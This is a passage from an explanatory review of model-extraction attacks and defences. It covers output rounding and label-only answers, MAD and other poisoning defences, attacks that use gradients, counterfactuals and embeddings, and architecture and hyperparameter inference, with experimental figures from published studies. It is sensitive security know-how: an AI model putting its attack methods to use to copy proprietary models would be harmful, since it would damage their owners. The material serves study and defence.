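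### Does returning less protect a model?

A provider can round its probabilities, return only the highest few, or return just a label. The 2019 figures above show how each option affects an attacker who trains a substitute model.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimals left the Caltech-256 copy with 99% of the accuracy it would otherwise have had. This barely affects honest customers, but it gave almost no protection here. Rounding protected some of Tramèr and colleagues' decision trees better, but training a network doesn't require exact values, because it averages over thousands of examples.

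Returning only the top few classes also takes little away from customers, who rarely need the rest. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* notes that two commercial services already did this in 2019: Clarifai returned the top 10 classes, and Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 from a list of more than 10,000. The paper expects attacks on such services to be less effective. But five classes out of 256 were enough for 96% of the accuracy obtained from full vectors, which suggests otherwise. Neither experiment shows whether the same holds for 20 classes out of 10,000.

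Label-only answers are the strictest version, and customers notice them. For example, a hospital that sends uncertain scans to a specialist can't identify those scans from labels alone. *Prediction Poisoning*, by Orekondy and colleagues, measures the change in output by its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the original probabilities and the new output. This distance is 0 for identical outputs and at most 2. Replacing probabilities with labels changed the output by about 1, give or take 0.5. In the sparrow example, turning (0.51, 0.47, 0.02) into (1, 0, 0) is a change of 0.98.

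How much protection a provider gains by returning only labels depends on who is attacking. Someone with only ImageNet photographs would have trouble copying a bird classifier from labels, but an attacker with a large collection of bird photographs would hardly be affected, and the provider can't choose which one it faces. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues list many attacks that use labels alone, including some by attackers with no real data.

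### Deliberately misleading probabilities

A provider can also falsify probabilities instead of withholding them. The mildest defences of this kind keep the most probable class the same, so the target's accuracy doesn't change. One of them, the reverse sigmoid that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, flattens the output and blurs the differences among the less likely classes.

Honest customers still get the right label, but the confidence values become much less informative. *Prediction Poisoning* measured this on MNIST using entropy, which is 0 bits when a model is certain and 3.32 bits when it gives ten classes equal probability. When the reverse sigmoid changed outputs by an L1 distance of 1, their average entropy was 3.02 bits, so a customer would have seen nearly equal probabilities for all ten digits.

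Orekondy and colleagues tried to choose the distortion that harms an attacker most. During training, each output moves the substitute's weights in some direction. Their defence, MAD (maximizing angular deviation), searches for false probabilities that turn this direction as far as possible from the one the true probabilities would produce, while keeping the L1 distance between the false and true probabilities within a fixed limit. The provider can't see the substitute, so it calculates the directions on a stand-in network. A stand-in with random weights worked best.

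For each query, MAD considers every class in turn and calculates the push that would result from an output of 100% for that class. It selects the class whose push deviates most from the true one, and mixes it into the real output:

false output = (1 − α) · real output + α · (100% for the selected class)

The limit on distortion determines α. Suppose the real output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and MAD selects the third class. With α = 0.2, the customer receives (0.56, 0.16, 0.28), and the first class still has the highest probability. With α = 0.5, the output becomes (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), and the customer gets a different label.

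MAD treats every query separately, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of a *Knockoff Nets* copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than one point. On bird images, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the target lost two points.

The bird result is less impressive compared with the paper's own figure for label-only answers. Returning only labels lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 23.4 points, which would put it at about 41.7%. A provider could have had the same protection by withholding probabilities, without making any of the target's labels wrong. MAD is more useful on simple tasks like MNIST, where withholding probabilities barely hinders an attacker.

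MAD mostly slows the attacker down. On CIFAR-10, the team measured how far it turned the substitute's training steps from the correct direction, using a version of the defence that knew the substitute's exact weights. At settings that kept the target's accuracy within 10% of normal, the average deviation was 24.9 degrees. A small step at that angle still makes about 91% of the progress of a correct step of the same length. Across their experiments, the team estimate that MAD made the attacker's queries 10 to 100 times less efficient.

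An attacker who suspects that the service has altered its probabilities can ignore them and train on the top label. This defeats any defence that keeps the top label correct, because the attacker is then no worse off than if the service had returned only labels. On CIFAR-10, where labels are nearly as good as probabilities, Orekondy and colleagues found that training on the top label restored up to the copy's full accuracy against both the reverse sigmoid and a version of MAD that preserves the label.

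The version of MAD that sometimes changes the label, and so gives customers some wrong answers, held up better. The copy remained 9 points less accurate than it would have been without the defence. The team also tried other architectures, other training algorithms, and repeated queries with cropped or flipped versions of the same image, but none of these helped the attacker as much as discarding the probabilities.

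### False answers for unfamiliar queries

A provider could limit the damage by giving false answers only to customers who look like attackers. Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed a defence like this in 2020, called adaptive misinformation, in which a second model supplies the incorrect answers. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* built a similar mechanism to find out how much attackers depend on unfamiliar queries, rather than to propose a defence. Its mechanism returns the real output if the target's confidence in its answer is above a threshold. Otherwise, it returns a fake output that looks statistically plausible but is unrelated to the real one.

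Confidence is a poor test of familiarity without some adjustment. The CIFAR-10 target was more than 90% confident on 59% of images of random noise. The team therefore raised the softmax temperature to 2 before applying the threshold, which left almost no noise images above 90%. It also lowered the target's confidence on genuine images, and some of those then received fake answers:

| Confidence threshold | Genuine CIFAR-10 images given fake answers | Target's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Target's accuracy, MNLI |
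| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the same thresholds reduced accuracy much less. A threshold of 95% lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 92.0%, but more of the attacker's queries got through. The team expect a better detector of unfamiliar inputs to improve this trade-off.

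The mechanism lowered the accuracy of attackers who relied on unfamiliar queries, in many settings to near or below that of an attacker who made no such queries. It was less effective against some text queries, which the target answered as confidently as real data. It also does little against an attacker with good in-distribution data, whose queries look the same as an honest customer's.

This defence harms customers with unusual inputs, who were already the most likely to get a wrong answer. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* points out that false answers may be unacceptable in some applications, such as malware detection. The paper is discussing DAWN, a method that occasionally returns false answers so that any copy inherits them as a watermark. The owner can later use the watermark to claim ownership of a stolen copy, but only if the thief lets the public query it.

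## What do explanations and embeddings reveal?

Some services return more than a label or a probability. A lender may have to tell applicants why its model turned them down, and a company that sells embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text or an image) has to return the whole list. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, 13 of them on extraction. They find no general ranking of explanation types by risk, because the risk depends on whether an explanation contains the information required for a given attack.

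### Gradients

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the model's output changes as each input feature changes. For an image, the service can show these rates as a heat map, also called a saliency map.

In a linear model, the rates are the weights themselves. The score is *w*·*x* + *b*, so raising feature *i* by one unit raises the score by *w*ᵢ. One query therefore reveals all *d* weights, and the score from the same query gives *b*, whereas an attacker with scores alone needs *d* + 1 queries. If the service returns the gradient of the probability instead, the attacker has one more step:

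gradient of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) · *w*

The earlier logistic regression has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. At (0, 0), the probability is 0.6225 and its gradient is (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.6225 · 0.3775 = 0.235 gives (2, −1), which is *w*.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a function called ReLU). As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays constant. When one neuron switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that neuron's contribution.

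Suppose a network has two neurons, which contribute (3, 0) and (3, 4) to the gradient when they are on. With both on, the gradient is (6, 4). If the second neuron switches off, the gradient becomes (3, 0), and the difference, (3, 4), is that neuron's contribution. The attacker moves along a random line through the input space, uses bisection to find each point where the gradient jumps, and subtracts the gradients on either side. The attacker can't tell from this whether a neuron switched on or off, so some contributions may have the wrong sign. The attacker then finds the correct signs by solving linear equations built from the network's ordinary outputs.

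For *h* hidden neurons, this takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries, however many input features there are. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights. An attacker who sees only ordinary outputs, each a single number, needs on the order of 78,500 queries. Gradients reduce that number because each one contains 784 numbers. The proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden neurons than input features. It also doesn't cover deeper networks.

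Milli and colleagues trained copies to match both the target's outputs and its gradients, and compared them with copies that matched only the outputs. The attacker had 10,000 images from the same dataset as the target's training images. On MNIST, a convolutional copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same design took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. The copies trained without gradients seem to have had the target's full output, not just its labels as Oksuz and colleagues describe, so gradients probably save even more queries compared with labels alone.

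Gradients also made up for poor data. When the attacker sent random noise instead of digits, the MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, and only 71% after 10,000 without. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 50% after 10 queries with gradients, and 11%, about as good as guessing, after 10,000 without. Probabilities likewise helped most when the attacker's queries were unlike the training data, but the effect of gradients was much larger.

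Explanations can also help an attacker who has no real data. Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues that generates its own queries and uses gradient explanations to improve them. Its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without explanations needed 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries would be hard to send unnoticed.

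Services often process gradients before displaying them, but this may not protect the model. SmoothGrad, a common method, averages the gradients of several noisy versions of the input. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, the smoothed gradient was practically as useful to the attacker as the raw one. MEGEX also worked with SmoothGrad on simpler image tasks, but less well on CIFAR-10.

Other explanations score the importance of each feature without giving its exact gradient. Yan and colleagues ran the same attack with and without such explanations, a comparison that Oksuz and colleagues consider unusually informative. The explanations added at most 1.25 points of accuracy on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues, used importance scores to choose which features to vary next. It needed 100 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on breast cancer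 data, but scores for individual pixels were too uninformative to help with images.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is an input similar to the customer's that would have received a different decision. In an example from *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020), a model predicted that a 33-year-old woman earned at most $50,000 a year. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would have changed if she had held a doctorate, made $33,703 in capital gains and worked 39 hours a week instead of 40.

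An attacker who sees only labels has to search for the decision boundary, and in the earlier example it took ten queries to locate one point on it. An exact counterfactual is the point on the boundary nearest to the input. With *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5, the model labels (0, 0) "yes", and the counterfactual is (−0.2, 0.1). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so its direction, (−2, 1), gives the ratio of the weights. The point itself then fixes the bias. A single query therefore reveals the whole boundary, but not the overall scale of the weights, which no number of labels would reveal either.

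Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this depends on how the service measures distance. If it minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual in the example is (−0.25, 0). The attacker gets a point on the boundary and learns that the first feature has the larger weight, but not how much larger. With such a distance, *d* + 1 counterfactuals are generally enough. Both results assume that the service always finds the nearest counterfactual and that the attacker knows which distance it uses.

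Counterfactuals help even more with decision trees. Khouna and colleagues start with the entire input space and request the counterfactual nearest its centre. Any feature that differs between the two points shows where the tree splits, so they cut the space there and repeat this in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, all of it has the same label.

In the earlier example, the tree outputs "yes" only for 637 among the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, so an attacker who sees only labels might have to try nearly every number. An attacker who asks for the nearest counterfactual to 500 gets 637, and five such queries are enough to recover the tree and confirm that nothing is missing. In Khouna and colleagues' experiments, this method copied decision trees exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack, and it also worked on random forests. But the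 service must let the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region, and in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features the tree uses.

For neural networks, the attacker generally trains a copy. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on small networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. For each query, the attacker received a label and one counterfactual, and trained the copy on both the input and the counterfactual. On the income task, which uses US census records, they compared attackers who knew different amounts about the data. One had real records that the target had not trained on, one knew only how common each value of each feature was, and one knew nothing and drew values at random. An attacker who didn't know the target's architecture tried five other architectures and kept the copy with the highest fidelity.

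| Attacker's data | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries, architecture unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real records | 89.0% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Frequencies of each feature's values | 86.2% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Random values | 82.3% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

Knowing the target's architecture gave the attacker no significant advantage, but the five alternatives were all fully connected networks much like the target. Data mattered more, though the attacker did not need real records. Although records made by drawing each feature separately describe some implausible people, with 1,000 queries they gave fidelity within two points of that achieved with real records.

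Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a copy without counterfactuals, using labels for 8,059 real records. Its fidelity was 81.3%, lower than that of the copy made with 1,000 random inputs. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of counterfactuals. The copy without them was 76.1% accurate, and about 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so it may have learned to give nearly everyone the same answer. On the reoffending task, the fidelity of the copy trained without counterfactuals ranged from 71% to 85% depending on its architecture, which also suggests that these baselines were poorly tuned.

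Part of the advantage may come from balance, since every counterfactual query gives the attacker one example from each side of the boundary. But the original input may be far from the boundary while the counterfactual is just across it, and a copy trained on both tends to put its boundary somewhere in between. *DualCF* (2022) corrects this shift by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives the attacker points near the boundary on both sides. It reports high fidelity with many fewer queries.

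Khouna and colleagues found that both attacks worked better on trees with approximate counterfactuals than with exact, nearest ones. They suggest that this is because the approximate ones were more varied. In Aïvodji and colleagues' experiments, the copy's fidelity also rose when the service returned several different counterfactuals per query.

### Embeddings

An encoder turns a text or image into an embedding, a vector that often has several hundred numbers, so that similar inputs get similar vectors. Customers use embeddings for search or to train their own small classifiers.

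An embedding of 768 16-bit numbers can hold up to 12,288 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for a label from 200 classes. As with probabilities, the actual information content is lower, but embeddings don't pass through a softmax that pushes most of the numbers close to zero. An attacker can train a copy to reproduce all 768 numbers, each of which supplies its own error signal. The copy is useful for many tasks because the embedding describes the input in general, not just its class. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes Vec2Text, a 2023 method that reconstructs text from its embedding, which would be impossible from a class label.

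Knowing which public model the encoder was built on could help the attacker even more. If the provider changed only that model's final linear layer, the attacker could calculate the layer's inputs. With 768 inputs, 769 suitable queries would determine all the layer's weights and biases, because each query gives one equation for every number in the embedding.

Most real attacks train a copy instead. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) summarises a 2023 study that found sentence encoders easy to steal through an API that returns only vectors. Some services also disclose the architecture family, such as BERT, and possibly the pre-training data. In a 2025 study, an attacker distilled commercial embedding models into smaller local ones that kept most of the originals' performance at retrieving relevant texts. The attacker had unlimited access to the API, so the result is weak evidence of how well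 the attack would work with few queries.

The provider of an encoder can't return labels instead of vectors, because customers need the vectors. It could add noise to them, but this also makes them less useful for search. *BESA* (2025) is an attack designed to undo such noise before training the copy.

### Explaining decisions while keeping the model secret

A company that sells classifications can return only labels, but one that makes decisions about people may have to explain its decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues read the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as requiring explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. Khouna and colleagues cite the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the EU AI Act. Otto and colleagues note that banks often face restrictions on using nonlinear models, and linear models are the easiest to extract.

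An owner can also lose legal protection when its model is extracted. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, current law protects machine learning models as trade secrets, so an owner can't enforce its rights over a model that has leaked.

One compromise is to make explanations less exact. Robust counterfactuals lie a set distance beyond the decision boundary, so that small changes don't reverse the decision. Otto and colleagues show that using them at most doubles the number of queries needed to extract a linear model if the attacker knows that set distance. If the service chooses counterfactuals by minimising straight-line distance, the attacker needs two queries instead of one.

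Adding noise to explanations has had mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues report that a simple perturbation of image explanations changed the accuracy of copies by at most 0.65 points. Ezzeddine and colleagues had more success with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit what an output reveals about any one training record. When they built it into the generator of counterfactuals, copies trained on those counterfactuals were not much better than copies trained without any. The explanations remained partly useful to customers. Applying differential privacy only when training the model doesn't have this effect, because it protects the training records but not the model's behaviour.

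*DualCF* suggests giving counterfactuals in only one direction, such as to rejected applicants but not to accepted ones. This would block the paper's own method, which requests the counterfactual of a counterfactual, but it would not protect a linear model that returns exact nearest counterfactuals, because an attacker could find the boundary from one rejected application and its counterfactual.

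Monitoring for suspicious queries becomes less effective as each answer reveals more. Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker needs only a few hundred queries, can choose them all in advance and can divide them among several accounts, so the queries may look like ordinary applications. Withholding explanations doesn't remove the threat entirely. Oksuz and colleagues describe how an attacker can derive explanations from an image classifier's predictions and keep part of the advantage that the service's own explanations would give.

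A more promising option is an explanation that a person can use but omits the numbers an attacker needs. A lender could list an applicant's three main reasons for rejection in order, without saying how much each counted. An attacker could still work out the ratio of two weights in a linear model by changing one feature until two reasons swapped places. But that would take a separate search for each feature, much like an attack with labels alone.

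## Does it help to know the architecture, and how is it found out?

An attacker needs to know what type of model the service runs to solve for its weights or search a decision tree for its leaves. An attacker who trains a copy doesn't need to know this, because any architecture that can learn the task will produce some kind of copy, but knowing the original model's architecture could still help.

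Knowing the target's architecture helps partly because a substitute with the same architecture can certainly represent the target's function. A linear classifier can't reproduce a curved boundary however many queries it learns from, and a network with too few neurons has a milder form of the same problem.

A substitute with the same architecture as the target would also be more likely to agree with it on inputs for which the attacker has no data. Many functions fit the same set of answers, and a network's architecture affects which one training produces. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so once it can recognise a beak in one corner it tends to recognise beaks elsewhere, whereas a fully connected network has to learn each position separately. Two convolutional networks are therefore likely to respond alike to pictures that neither was trained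 on.

Finally, the attacker would have fewer designs to try. This saves computing time but not queries, because the attacker can train every candidate on the same answers and keep the one that best reproduces a few answers held back from training.

### Matching and mismatched substitutes

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* also compared two pre-trained substitutes, ResNet-34 and VGG16, using the same ImageNet queries as before and full probability vectors. Two of the targets were pre-trained ResNet-34s, and the other two were small networks with five and nine layers, trained from random starting weights. The table gives accuracy, with the recovery ratio in brackets.

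| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 substitute | VGG16 substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97) | 90.1% (0.92) |
| Traffic signs, five layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59) | 56.2% (0.61) |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93) | 82.9% (0.87) |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73) | 64.7% (0.76) |

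Against the pre-trained targets, the matching substitute, ResNet-34, was about five points more accurate than VGG16. ResNet-34 doesn't seem to be a better learner in general, because VGG16 was slightly more accurate against the small networks. Together, these results are mild evidence that matching the architecture helps, though the paper reports only one figure for each pair of target and substitute.

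The much larger fall, from 0.97 to 0.59 on traffic signs, is harder to interpret. The paper lists a mismatched architecture among the conditions that weaken the attack. But unlike the substitutes, the small targets also had no pre-training, and their optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) was Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent. The fall therefore can't be put down to architecture alone. The paper also didn't try a five-layer substitute, which would have shown how much an attacker gains by knowing the design.

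In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of architecture from that of pre-training. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10: SimpleNet, with about 5 million weights; a ResNet-34 with about 21 million, trained from scratch; and another ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights. The attacker received only hard labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The figures are fidelity on test images.

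| Substitute | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 91.7% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 92.0% | 93.5% | 96.8% |

SimpleNet was the worst substitute for copying a SimpleNet target. ResNet-34 was the best against all three targets, including the one with a different architecture. With only 1,000 queries, however, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-34 by 1 to 4 points against every target. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose a substitute's size to suit the amount and complexity of their data, regardless of the target's size.

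These results also show that a large pre-trained substitute can copy a small network trained from scratch when the queries are good. The mismatch therefore did not make the poor copies in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* inevitable.

The clearest comparison used 45,000 artificial images from an image generator. A SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch reached a fidelity of 68.35% against the SimpleNet target and 68.34% against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but only 51.01% against the pre-trained ResNet-34. With this many images, the target's architecture made no difference, but pre-training the target lowered fidelity by 17 points. With 5,000 to 20,000 queries, fidelity was 3 to 5 points higher when the target and substitute shared an architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the substitute the way the owner trained the target, from scratch or from pre-trained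 weights.

### Size and input resolution

If the attacker has to guess the model's size, too large is usually safer than too small. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, studied models that companies install on local devices instead of central servers. They trained one network design at three widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacked each version with 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Against the narrowest target, a substitute of the same width had a recovery ratio of 0.43, and one ten times as wide had 0.57. Against the widest target, the narrow substitute had a ratio of 0.26, and one of the target's width had 0.39.

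The same held across different designs. When the target was a VGG19, a VGG19 substitute recovered 0.90 of the target's accuracy on indoor scenes and 0.93 on Caltech-256. A ResNet-101, a large network of another type, recovered 0.90 and 0.94. The smaller VGG16 recovered only 0.83 and 0.86, although its design is much closer to the target's.

Input resolution mattered more than architecture in these experiments. An image network accepts pictures of a fixed size, so the service resizes whatever it receives to fit. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 targets on pictures of birds at four resolutions and copied each target with ResNet-50 substitutes at the same four resolutions, using 60,000 queries. The table gives recovery ratios.

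| Target's resolution | Substitute at 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 224 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

A substitute that takes smaller images than the target loses detail that the target can use. If the substitute takes larger images, the mismatch corrupts its training labels. When the attacker sends a sharp 224-pixel photograph to a 32-pixel target, the target classifies a blurred, shrunken copy, and the substitute learns to give that answer for the sharp photograph. Blurring the test pictures in the same way reverses part of the loss. It raised the recovery ratio from 0.15 to 0.35 for the 32-pixel target and 224-pixel substitute.

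Across three datasets and two sources of queries, the matching resolution gave the best result in 44 of 48 cases. In some cases, 30,000 queries at the right resolution produced a better copy than 90,000 at the wrong one.

Lee and colleagues report that an attacker who estimates the target's resolution can do up to 5.8 times better than one who knows nothing. The 5.8 figure comes from a target with a resolution of 128 pixels, which the attacker estimated at 129. The attacker's substitute reached a recovery ratio of 0.87 on birds, compared with 0.15 for a 32-pixel substitute. But an attacker who knew nothing and chose the common size of 224 pixels would also have reached 0.87. Knowing the resolution helps most when the target's is unusually low.

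Resolution may also help explain why the small networks in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* were copied poorly. The study's traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 images were 32 pixels wide, and the team enlarged them to 224 for the pre-trained networks. The small targets probably worked at 32 pixels while the substitutes worked at 224.

### When both sides start from the same public model

An attacker who knows a target's architecture often also knows which public model its owner started from. If the owner changed little, the attacker then has most of the weights too. The way to adapt a public model that takes the least compute is linear probing, in which the owner leaves the pre-trained network (the backbone) unchanged and trains only a new final layer. An attacker with the same backbone then needs to copy only that layer.

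Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested whether this is better than using the strongest public backbone. Their attacker had 5,000 ImageNet photographs and received hard labels. The targets included small (ViT-S) and medium (ViT-B) vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The strongest backbone was the large version, ViT-L, which has 303 million weights. The table gives fidelity.

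| Target's backbone | Indoor scenes, same backbone | Indoor scenes, ViT-L | Caltech-256, same backbone | Caltech-256, ViT-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 41.9% | 40.2% | 25.3% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 45.2% | 39.6% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 39.8% | 36.7% | 38.3% | 56.8% |
| ViT-S | 58.7% | 49.7% | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B | 51.5% | 46.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |

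Differences of a point or two mean little here, because Raj and Varma attacked ViT-L targets with ViT-L substitutes in both sets of experiments, and the results for what appears to be the same attack differed by up to 2 points.

Sharing the backbone helped against both transformers, by 5 to 9 points. Against the ResNets, it helped in most cases on indoor scenes but hurt by 7 to 21 points on Caltech-256. The result for ResNet-18 is surprising because the attacker already had every weight except those in the last layer. But that layer has 256 · (512 + 1) = 131,328 weights and biases. Five thousand labels from 256 classes carry at most 40,000 bits, so they leave most of the layer undetermined, and a backbone with better features can compensate for the missing information. With precise probabilities instead of labels, about 513 suitable queries could in principle determine the whole layer.

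Raj and Varma conclude more broadly that models built on large pre-trained transformers are easier to steal. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-L substitute agreed with a ViT-L target on 94.3% of images and with a ResNet-18 target on only 73.2%. But that ResNet-18 was only 80.7% accurate, and less accurate targets are harder to match. When the owner fine-tuned every layer, the transformer target was no easier to copy than the ResNet. The ViT-L substitute agreed with a ViT-B target on 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images and with a ResNet-34 target on 94.0%.

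### When the attacker knows the whole training process

In the Fashion-MNIST experiment described at the start, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the training images and the target's architecture, optimiser and all optimiser settings. In different runs, they also reproduced the target's starting weights, its batch order (the random order in which training uses small groups of examples), both or neither.

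| Inputs | Neither | Same starting weights | Same batch order | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Reproducing only the starting weights or only the batch order was no better than reproducing neither. Different starting weights lead to different networks that fit the training images about equally well, and the same starting weights lead to a different network if the batch order changes. These networks agree on typical images but can differ on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues found that the copies were most faithful on the images most representative of their class.

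Even with both reproduced, the copies fell well short of 100%. The paper attributes the remaining difference to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the training. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each training step builds on the previous one, so small differences can grow over thousands of steps until they change the class of a borderline image. Making the attacker's own computer deterministic would not reproduce the rounding on the owner's.

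Hardware may not account for the whole difference. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes the test as running the owner's training procedure twice, but according to the original paper, the copies learned from labels that the target supplied. If the target itself learned from the dataset's own labels, its training data differed slightly from that of the copies.

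Jagielski and Papernot call an attacker with this much knowledge clearly unrealistic. Someone who knows only the architecture faces the same randomness in training and also lacks the training data, so knowing the architecture isn't enough to train an exact copy. Computing the weights directly, which the next section covers, avoids the randomness of training.

### How attackers find out the design

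The simplest method is to guess from the task, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind. Public information can narrow the guess. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an owner may have released a smaller, distilled version of the model or built it on a well-known public one. An attacker with access to the hardware running the model can sometimes learn its design from physical by-products of the computation.

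A model's answers can also give clues to its architecture. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on the outputs of other classifiers. They first trained 10,000 networks to recognise MNIST digits, varying the number of layers, the activation function, the optimiser, the share of the data used and other choices. This took 40 days of GPU time. After discarding the less accurate networks and combining some of the rest into ensembles, they had 11,282 models with known designs.

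They then sent the same 100 digit images to 5,000 of these models. Each model returned ten probabilities for each image, 1,000 in total, and a small network learned to predict 12 of the model's design choices from them. An attacker can inspect an unfamiliar model by sending it the same 100 images and passing its outputs to this network.

The predictions were right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for random guessing. Accuracy was about 95% for whether the model used max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region), compared with 50% for guessing. For the number of convolutional layers, it was 67.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

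This method depends heavily on how detailed the outputs are:

| Output for each of the 100 images | Average accuracy over 12 design choices |
| --- | --- |
| Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| Full probability vector | 73.4% |

Good digit classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, so that digit reveals little about a model's architecture. They disagree more about the least likely digit, which few services would report. An attacker who sees detailed outputs can therefore partly make up for not knowing the architecture in advance.

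An attacker who receives only labels can do better with specially made images. Oh and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image until networks with max pooling tended to classify it as "1" and networks without it as "0". From the single label an unfamiliar network gave this image, they could tell whether it used max pooling 94.8% of the time. Most other design choices were harder to detect this way, and the average accuracy over all 12 was 52.7%. Combining 100 specially made images with full scores raised the average to 80.1%. Such images look unnatural, so a provider could notice them.

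The attacker needs a collection of models that resemble the target. Oh and colleagues trained their predictor only on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four. It kept 77% of its advantage over guessing, or 81% with specially made images. Training thousands of large networks would take far more computation than training digit classifiers, so for ImageNet the researchers used 19 public networks from five families, such as ResNet and VGG, and tried only to identify the family of a network they had held back. With 100 queries, they succeeded 90.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

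Knowing the family helped somewhat in making adversarial examples. When Oh and colleagues made examples to fool several families at once, networks misclassified 82.2% of them. When they made examples for the predicted family, the figure was 85.7%. Knowing the family for certain would have raised it only to 86.2%, while examples made with the target's own weights succeeded every time.

### Recovering training settings

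Some design choices affect only how a model learns. One of these hyperparameters is the regularisation strength λ, which penalises large weights to stop the model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. Training minimises

loss + λ · penalty

*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) shows how to calculate λ from a trained model. The gradient of the loss plus λ times the gradient of the regularization term is zero at the minimum, so an attacker who knows the weights and the training data can solve for λ.

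Take a model that predicts *y* as *w* · *x*, with two training examples, (*x*, *y*) = (1, 2) and (2, 3). The loss is the sum of squared errors, and the penalty is *w*². Setting the gradient to zero gives

λ = [1 · (2 − *w*) + 2 · (3 − 2*w*)] / *w*

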